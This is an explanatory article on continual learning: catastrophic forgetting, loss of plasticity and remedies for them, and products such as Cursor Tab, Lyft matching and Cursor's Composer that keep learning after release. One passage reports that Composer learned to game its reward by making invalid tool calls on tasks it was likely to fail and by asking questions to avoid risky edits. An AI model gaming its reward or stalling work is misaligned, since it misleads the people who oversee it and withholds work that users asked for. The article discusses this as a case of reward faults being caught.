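penalty = (λ / 2) × importance × (current weight − old weight)², summed over all weights

A larger λ is meant to protect old tasks more. In the bridge example, EWC would resist changes to the weight for "wooden" and leave the weight for "long" free to change. At the best settings tested, EWC improved PPO's backward transfer only from −0.904 to −0.764. Raising λ from 1 to 10 didn't reduce forgetting, and it halved the small benefit that earlier tasks gave to later ones.

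Parallel parking caused a different problem. Even after a million steps of practice on that task alone, PPO succeeded only about 60% of the time. The researchers had designed the reward for perpendicular parking, and it favoured cars that faced the same way as the target. In parallel parking, a car facing the opposite way may be just as well parked, but the reward still favoured turning round. PPO learned the task only after the researchers changed the reward and retuned the algorithm's settings. Continued learning could not have fixed the problem, because the reward didn't fit the task.

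*Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a small study, with one algorithm for each general approach and only three runs of Drama. PPO also trained Drama's policy, so Drama's forgetting is weak evidence about whether world models forget. PPO's near-total forgetting is more striking because the tasks differed only in the angle of the spaces. How forgetting depends on the similarity between tasks is still an open question, according to the paper.

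### Networks that stop learning

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed that standard networks become less adaptable as they keep learning. An agent that has forgotten how to park may therefore be unable to learn it again.

One experiment used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to create thousands of small tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The network trained on 1,200 pictures, was tested on 200 others, and then moved on to a new pair. The tasks didn't get harder, so a decline in test scores meant that the network was getting worse at learning. Forgetting couldn't explain the decline, because each test covered only the pair the network had just trained on.

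The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did no better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers. In an earlier version of the work, Dohare (2023), accuracy fell from 89% to 77%. Changing the step size affected when the decline began but didn't prevent it.

Dohare and colleagues used the learning algorithm PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot called an ant, which earned reward mainly for moving forwards. They changed the friction between its feet and the floor every 2 million time steps, so it had to keep adjusting how it walked. On average over 100 runs, PPO did well until the first change, then got worse and worse.

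PPO also failed when the friction never changed. Its average performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Dohare and colleagues attribute this to the agent both forgetting a good policy and being unable to relearn it. Researchers usually stop such experiments after about 3 million steps, which helps explain why the collapse had attracted little attention.

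Three changes inside the networks accompanied the decline. First, some units, the network's artificial neurons, went *dead*. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If it outputs zero for every example, gradient descent doesn't change its incoming weights, so it may never recover. In a test with handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the units had died after 800 tasks. Second, the weights grew, which tends to slow learning. Third, many of the remaining units came to duplicate one another.

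These changes only partly explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches units off during training, made the problem worse without noticeably affecting any of the three. *The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning*, a later study, still describes the mechanisms as insufficiently understood.

Loss of plasticity also takes time to appear. In another test, a network learned 100 categories of pictures, five at a time. Until it had learned 40, it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same categories, but it later fell behind. Dohare and colleagues therefore expect the problem to matter less for a model that developers fine-tune a few times than for one that learns indefinitely.

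### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard method for calculating the gradient in a neural network. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, adds a few steps after each ordinary update:

1. Score each unit's usefulness. The score is a running average of the size of the unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, while a dead unit contributes nothing.
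2. Exclude young units. A new unit has a score of zero and would otherwise be replaced at once, so it is safe for a set number of updates, such as 100 in the ImageNet test.
3. Work out how many units are due for replacement. In a layer of 512 mature units with a replacement rate of 0.00001, the algorithm replaces one unit about every 200 updates.
4. Reinitialise the unit with the lowest score. It gets small random incoming weights, as at the start of training, and outgoing weights of zero, so that at first it has no effect on the network's output.

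This gives the network a steady supply of fresh units without much disturbing the ones it is using. In the ImageNet test, continual backpropagation did better than every other method and showed no decline over 5,000 tasks. On the 5,000th task, it reached its best accuracy after ten passes through the training images, while a completely reset network needed about 125. Combined with a mild penalty on large weights, it also kept the ant walking well as the friction changed.

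A later paper, *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), found the same problem but got different results for two remedies. Networks trained with ordinary backpropagation lost plasticity in every test. Continual backpropagation prevented the loss in every test except the one that gradually added categories of picture, where Dohare and colleagues had found it completely effective. A penalty on large weights failed on the ImageNet pairs, where Dohare and colleagues had found that it worked well. Which remedy works may therefore depend on details of the set-up.

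### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

Richard Sutton, one of the inventors of continual backpropagation, says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind that algorithm, according to Sequoia Capital's overview of its interview with him and Khurram Javed.

But continual backpropagation in its current form "does not tackle the forgetting problem", according to the 2024 paper that Sutton co-wrote. The algorithm scores units only by their contribution to current data. Suppose one unit matters for perpendicular parking and is inactive in every other task. After the car moves on to other tasks, the unit's score shrinks by 1% per update and falls below a hundredth of its old value within 459 updates. The unit is then a strong candidate for replacement, so continual backpropagation could speed up forgetting.

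Sutton may have a later version in mind. Dohare and colleagues suggest keeping a long-term score of which units had been useful. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines a design by Sutton in which the agent learns a separate step size for every weight. In the bridge example, a tiny step size for "wooden" and a large one for "long" would let the van learn about the new bridge without forgetting the old one. However, the agent would have to discover which weights to protect before it knew which skills it would need again.

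Replay is proven to reduce forgetting, but Sutton probably wouldn't consider it a solution. In a set of slides, Sutton, Dohare and colleagues call replay buffers "an acknowledgement" that deep learning doesn't work for continual learning. The parking study gives his optimism some support by showing that one network can hold all four skills, but not that it can learn them in sequence without storing old data. Dohare and colleagues' experiments weren't designed to test that.

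### Why reinforcement learning may forget less in language models

Forgetting is also a problem when developers fine-tune a language model for a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on mathematics, science questions and using software tools. They also trained a robot model to pick up a can. After each kind of training, they tested the models on unrelated skills. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had kept more of their old skills.

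A task often has many correct answers. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 10% of the time and C 30% of the time, and both A and B are correct. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and gets a reward for A or B. In the idealised case that Shenfeld and colleagues analyse, it drops C and keeps A and B in the same proportion, ending with 86% A and 14% B. Supervised fine-tuning on a textbook where the answer is always B pushes the model towards 100% B. Both models end up always right, but the fine-tuned one has changed far more.

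*KL divergence* measures the size of such a change:

KL = sum over all answers of (new probability × ln(new probability / old probability))

The KL divergence is 0.36 for the first model and 2.30 for the second. In an experiment with a small image network, this measure accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting. Swapping the old and new probabilities in the formula raised that to 96%. In language models, the swapped version accounted for 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL divergence only on the new task, so a developer could track it without listing every old skill the model might lose.

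Reinforcement learning has no protection against forgetting beyond this tendency to stay close to the original model. In the image experiment, the researchers worked out which correct labels would change the network least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also tested another group's suggestion that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it penalises wrong answers. An algorithm that learned only from the model's own correct answers did about as well as one that also learned from its mistakes.

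In the parking study, PPO also learned from its own actions, yet it forgot almost everything. One likely reason is that the car's network was small and trained from scratch. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that large robot models trained with reinforcement learning on one task after another avoided catastrophic forgetting without any special protection against it. The paper attributes this partly to the models' size and earlier training. A network with billions of weights can change in so many directions that updates for different tasks are less likely to interfere with each other.

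The contrast with supervised fine-tuning may be smaller than it first appeared. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning forgets far less than earlier studies had found. Forgetting was severe when developers chose settings to get the last bit of improvement on the new task, both with supervised fine-tuning and with *self-distillation*, which trains a model on its own outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by training dozens of models with different settings and comparing the best trade-offs each method could achieve. But their language models had only 3 billion parameters, and they say they don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

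Replay also needs less data when it uses the model's own outputs. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a series of tasks. In the hardest case, ordinary fine-tuning had a backward transfer of −13.93 points. Replaying the model's own answers to earlier tasks improved this to −2.29 with a replay budget of 1%, and to −0.65 with 10%. With the 1% budget, there was 46% less forgetting than with conventional replay. The developer still has to keep some material from every earlier task.

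Some apparent forgetting may be a failure to recognise which skill a situation requires. In a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan proposes that a model able to work out the current task from its input could also update its weights more selectively.

### Whether the remedies work together

An agent that learns for years needs to retain old skills and stay able to learn new ones. Meinert and colleagues' review shows that most remedies address one of these needs but leave another problem unsolved.

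| Remedy | What it does | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | Protects weights that old tasks need | Protection builds up, with no rule for lifting it when old knowledge becomes wrong |
| Replay | Keeps practising old skills | Storage, computation and outdated data |
| Separate weights for each task | Prevents overwriting | The network grows or runs out of room, and usually has to be told which task it faces |
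| Continual backpropagation | Frees little-used units for new learning | Skills that are not in current use have no protection |

Combining two remedies may not give the benefits of both. For example, EWC would protect the weights of a unit that matters only for an old task, while continual backpropagation would replace the unit. Replay might fit better with continual backpropagation, because practising old tasks would keep the unit active and its score high. But this combination would have to be tested, and it would still have the drawbacks of replay.

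Meinert and colleagues describe one method, CLEAR, that has met both needs in a limited test. CLEAR trains the network on both new and replayed experience, and to imitate its own earlier behaviour. As the network cycled through several tasks, it kept its old skills and learned an extra task about as quickly late in training as early on. The test didn't include a change that made old behaviour wrong. Imitating the past would do harm after such a change.

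Another method, PT-DQN, splits each value estimate into a permanent part that changes slowly and a temporary part that changes quickly. For the van, the permanent estimate for the bridge might stay near 9.9 while a temporary correction of −4.9 kept the van on the road. In one version, the correction gradually fades, so the van would eventually try the bridge again. It would then discover any repair, but it would also keep going back if the bridge were still weak.

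PT-DQN has also passed a test without resets, in the simulated Jelly Bean World, where the rewards changed on a schedule hidden from the agent. Such tests are uncommon. The parking study and the ant experiments both used resets. In two walking tasks, Lifelong Hopper and Lifelong Ant, the target speed changes without a reset, but the agent tested on them started with recorded data and had access to the reward function. The Rusting Pendulum had no resets either, but its learner had no hidden units that could go dead.

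Meinert and colleagues list ten properties that a continual learner should have. Besides stability and plasticity, the list includes working within fixed limits on memory and computation, linking actions to consequences that come much later, and revising a model of the world. To their knowledge, no published test has shown all ten in one agent. They propose a small persistent world in which researchers could test many of these properties together in a single uninterrupted run.

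They call their list opinionated and accept that an agent could learn continually without every item on it. A parking system might need only a few. The remedies haven't been tested together, so it isn't known whether they conflict. Their separate successes are weak evidence that they would work together, because each remedy may rely on memory, computation or information that the others also need or that a deployed agent wouldn't have.

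Choosing an algorithm's settings raises the same difficulty. Researchers often run an agent's whole simulated lifetime many times, then report the settings that worked best. An agent in use has only one lifetime, and its designers must choose the settings before they know what situations it will face. Nolle and colleagues imitated this constraint by tuning their agents only on perpendicular parking, and the settings they chose were unsuitable for parallel parking.

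## Products that keep learning after release

A deployed agent has only one lifetime, but a few companies let their products learn during it. Behdin and colleagues cite two such products, a code editor and a ride-hailing service, to support their view that most deployed reinforcement learning systems should keep learning while in use.

### The case for learning in use

The argument applies to what Behdin and colleagues call *measurable deployment*, which has two conditions. First, the agent can't reach an optimal policy because its memory, computing power, data or training time is too limited for the world it works in. Second, it still receives a reward that its designers can trust. Any policy it settles on could then be improved, and the reward contains information about how. They conclude that this is a continual problem in the sense defined earlier, in which the best agents never stop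 learning.

They name four sources of change that wear away the value of a fixed policy:

- **The agent's own actions.** An automated trading strategy moves the market it trades in.
- **Outside dynamics.** Seasons change, hardware ages and customers' habits shift.
- **Changing goals.** A company adds a safety rule or starts to care more about one objective than another.
- **Novelty.** Situations arise that never occurred in training, including rare disasters that the agent treats as impossible because it has never met one.

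The argument for continued learning is weakest when it moves from the best possible agents to the algorithms engineers actually have. The simulated ant trained continuously with PPO eventually failed in every episode, so a copy frozen at its peak would have done better. Behdin and colleagues distinguish the problem from the methods for solving it and accept that the methods have faults. Whether a particular product should keep learning is therefore partly an empirical question.

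### Cursor Tab

Cursor is a code editor whose Tab feature uses a language model to predict a programmer's next edit as they type. The programmer can accept the prediction by pressing the Tab key. Cursor's post *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) explains how the company trains the model on users' responses. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so there is plenty of feedback.

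Wrong suggestions distract people, and sometimes nobody could guess what a programmer will do next, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion produces a positive average reward only if p, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 25%. The average reward is 0.15 when that chance is 40% and -0.15 when it is 10%.

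The training method is a *policy gradient*. For each suggestion, the training program calculates which changes to the weights would make that suggestion more likely, multiplies them by the reward, and averages the results over many suggestions. This makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely.

The average is correct only if the suggestions came from the current model. If an update cuts the chance of a suggestion from 50% to 10%, the old records contain it five times too often. Cursor therefore releases the updated model to its users, collects new responses and updates the model again. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

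Cursor reports that the resulting model shows 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If people use the editor as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions barely changes, because 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would show 79 and users would still accept about 25, so rejected suggestions would fall from 75 to about 54. The benefit is fewer interruptions, which was Cursor's aim.

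It is hard to tell whether anything else contributed to the improvement because Jain doesn't describe how Cursor compared the two models. The post also has no comparison with a copy that stopped learning, so it doesn't show how quickly such a copy would have become outdated.

### Lyft

Every few seconds, the ride-hailing company Lyft scores each possible pairing of waiting riders and available drivers, then chooses the set of matches with the highest total score. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally et al., 2023) describes a system that accounts for where each trip will leave the driver, which Lyft introduced in all its markets in 2021. Sending the nearest driver to each rider would ignore where the driver ends up.

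The system estimates the value of an available driver at each place and time, meaning the money that driver can expect to earn over the following hours. The reward is what the driver earns from a trip, or zero for waiting. After each trip, the system updates the value of the place where the driver started:

new value = old value + α × (fare + γᵈ × value at destination − old value)

Here d is the length of the trip and α is the step size. This is the rule from the van example, except that the result of a trip now also includes what the driver can earn afterwards.

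Suppose the system estimates that an available driver in Oakland at 7 a.m. is worth $225. A driver there gets a $45 fare to San Francisco, where an available driver is worth $200. Ignoring the discount, the trip was worth $245, $20 more than expected. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for Oakland rises to $227. The system treats every four seconds of waiting as a trip with no fare, so the estimates gradually fall for places where drivers sit idle.

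The same quantities determine the matches. If another rider offers $60 for a trip to a suburb where a driver is worth only $150, that trip is worth $210, or $15 less than the driver could expect on average. The $45 trip is the better match despite its lower fare. (The real score also allows for cancellations.)

Azagirre and colleagues calculated each value as a weighted sum of numbers for zones, times of day and types of vehicle. They didn't use a neural network because they considered it too opaque for such a critical part of the business. A weighted sum also has no hidden units that can go dead, so Lyft's success with it is little evidence of whether large networks can learn for years.

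Conditions in a city change too fast for occasional retraining to track closely. In Miami, the estimated values rose above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and returned to similar levels several days later. Earlier systems of this kind learned from stored data and kept their estimates fixed for up to a week. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* also describes a system that relies on periodic retraining.

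Lyft couldn't test the system by giving it to half of its users, because both halves would be in the same city. If the new algorithm moved drivers to where riders needed them, riders in the other half would benefit too. Lyft instead ran a *switchback* experiment, which turned the algorithm on and off for everyone in a region at once. It assigned blocks of time to the new or old algorithm, partly at random, then reversed the assignment the following week so that it could compare the two algorithms on, for example, a Monday morning. It discarded the data from just before and after each switch. Most measurements took two or three hours to settle after the new algorithm was turned on, so the blocks had to be more than four hours long and the experiment took a month.

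| Measure | Change with the new algorithm |
|---|---|
| Requests for which Lyft found no driver | −13% |
| Cancellations by riders | −3% |
| Trips with a five-star rating | +1% |
| Lyft's revenue over a year | More than $30 million extra |

The revenue figure comes from Lyft's internal models, and most of the researchers worked there. The experiment is much stronger evidence than Cursor's two percentages, but it compared the new system with the old matching algorithm, which didn't look ahead in this way. It shows that a system that both looked ahead and learned in use worked better than one that did neither. To measure how much the continued learning contributed, Lyft would have needed to include periods in which the value estimates stayed frozen, like the saved copies of the pendulum agent.

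### Who decides when and what to learn

Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can be a form of continual learning, but they object to retraining that happens only when people notice a problem. Performance then declines until someone steps in, recovers, and declines again. They want an agent that decides for itself when and how to update.

Cursor Tab doesn't meet that standard, because engineers built the pipeline and set its pace. With a two-hour cycle, though, each update changes so little that users may not notice the difference. Lyft comes closer, since its estimates change after every trip without anyone's approval.

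People still do all the work of learning what these products should optimise. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub says it first optimised its code assistant, Copilot, for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. Cursor's simplified reward has the same flaw. One long suggestion with an 80% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.55, while ten fragments with a 90% chance each have a combined expected reward of 6.5. Cursor's actual reward takes the size of a suggestion into account, and GitHub began to count the characters that users accepted and kept. People had to correct the measure in both cases, because an algorithm that maximises acceptance does not check whether acceptance is the right measure.

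Lyft's engineers also had to intervene, because an early version of their system overlooked some details of the market and recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases. Learning from more trips would probably not have helped if the model left those details out.

Both products therefore learn continually, but within limits that people set. They deal well with changing conditions and, in Lyft's case, with the effects of their own actions. An engineer is still needed when the goals change or an opportunity falls outside the listed actions. Both products also get unusually quick and plentiful feedback, so they are weak evidence of how well continual learning would work in systems that get a clear result once a year.

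### A large model that learns from its users

Cursor has since extended the method to Composer, a language-model agent that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) from people using the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all of the model's weights. It then runs tests and releases the new version if there are no significant regressions.

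Training on real sessions is meant to remove a distribution shift. Jackson and colleagues say that engineers can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately but not the programmer. Using real sessions avoids the need to simulate either.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. A/B tests suit Cursor better than Lyft because one programmer's session hardly affects another's. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. The gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or the margins of error.

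Composer also learned to exploit faults in the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, such as a broken request to read a file, so those attempts could never earn a negative reward. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The problem was harder to recognise because asking is often the right thing to do. The rate of editing would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than with a simulator. That is true of tricks that annoy users, but they may not notice one that pleases them, such as writing code that looks right but fails months later.

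Research groups are working on more general versions. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) extract lessons from users' sessions and then train them into the model's weights. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) study agents that meet each situation only once and can't reset it.

### Whether notes are enough

The weights of most language models in use still don't change after release. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, even an assistant that seems to remember its user is looking up stored text. People disagree about whether this is an adequate substitute for updating the weights.

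The researcher Nathan Lambert thinks continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning without any special method. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel describes and then rejects a version of this view. The argument is that new employees often need six months to become useful, so a model whose input could hold six months of experience could learn the job from that input without any change to its weights.

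An agent that read and wrote a million tokens per working day would accumulate about 125 million in six months, while Transformer puts the largest inputs at one to two million. The agent would have to summarise its experience or search through it, and could lose something important either way.

Patel thinks that what a model learns from use must be fed back into its weights. He argues that a store that grows with every user and lesson becomes unmanageable, whereas compressing experience into weights helps a model generalise. He also objects to the waste. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users, which reveals what people need and where the model fails but does almost nothing to improve the model.

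Part of this disagreement comes from confusing learning one person's preferences with combining what millions of copies have learned. An assistant may be able to do the first from notes. The second is harder, and the case for updating weights is stronger there, although copies could also share notes. Behdin and colleagues allow that learning through the input may count as continual learning, but they consider it an open question whether a limited input lets an agent work out which earlier actions led to a result, or explore effectively.

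*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, which compared research agents with and without resets, provides some evidence about notes and saved work, because the agents' weights never changed. The agents built prediction models in series of three to five related tasks, usually with 30 minutes per task. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents that kept their earlier work led those that started afresh by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the end, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Keeping earlier work substantially improved the final result only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 7.6 points. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did slightly worse with their earlier work than without it.

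Another experiment tested whether the content of the notes mattered. Four of the agents started every task afresh and received cards summarising earlier experiments from either related or unrelated tasks. Relevant cards improved the first solution for three agents but slowed their search for better ones, and the fourth showed the opposite pattern. For two agents, relevant and irrelevant cards improved the final result by similar amounts compared with no cards. Some agents also applied an old lesson where it no longer held, much as the averaging learner kept relying on the bridge.

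These results suggest that an agent can keep its experience without using it well. They don't show that changing the weights would work better, because the study didn't test that. Most comparisons were run only once, and the series of at most five tasks were far shorter than six months in a job.

### Testing a system that changes

One safety argument for frozen systems is that users get the version developers tested. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* quotes Gabe Goodhart, who works on AI at the company, as saying "Modern AI relies on static weights to build trust". A model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users. People could also deliberately corrupt it through their feedback. Transformer adds that even well-meaning users could make it forget its original training, including how to behave appropriately.

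Behdin and colleagues reply that even a frozen policy can become unsafe. For example, a robot arm's joints may wear until it no longer moves accurately, or a new regulation may forbid something the policy does. They recommend continuous monitoring, repeated comparisons like Lyft's, and a fallback policy that engineers can switch to if the learner misbehaves.

With frequent updates, more faulty versions may reach users, but each may be in use for less time. A company that released a version every five hours would release about 1,750 a year. Suppose one version in 100 has a dangerous fault and tests catch 95% of those. About one faulty version a year would reach users, compared with one in 500 years for a company that released four versions a year. But the faulty version would be in use for five hours instead of three months, so the expected time that users spend with a faulty version is the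 same. This holds only if the next update removes the fault. If nobody notices the fault, the next version may have it too, since training continues from the same weights.

An agent can also forget a safety rule, just as it can forget a skill. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, trained simulated robots under changing conditions. One had to run without exceeding 3.2 metres per second while the researchers removed or restored a leg every million steps. Existing methods generally failed to both stay within the safety limits and remember earlier conditions. Two modified versions of EWC, the method that protects important weights, only partly solved the problem. The test was easier than real use in some ways, because the robots were told when conditions changed and had to respect the limits only on average.

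The safety case for letting a product learn after release is therefore much stronger for some products than for others. If Lyft's algorithm makes a mistake, somebody waits longer for a car. Lyft also had a good fallback, because its experiment had repeatedly switched whole cities back to the old algorithm. If engineers leave a fallback untouched for years, it is itself a frozen policy and may no longer be safe when they need it.
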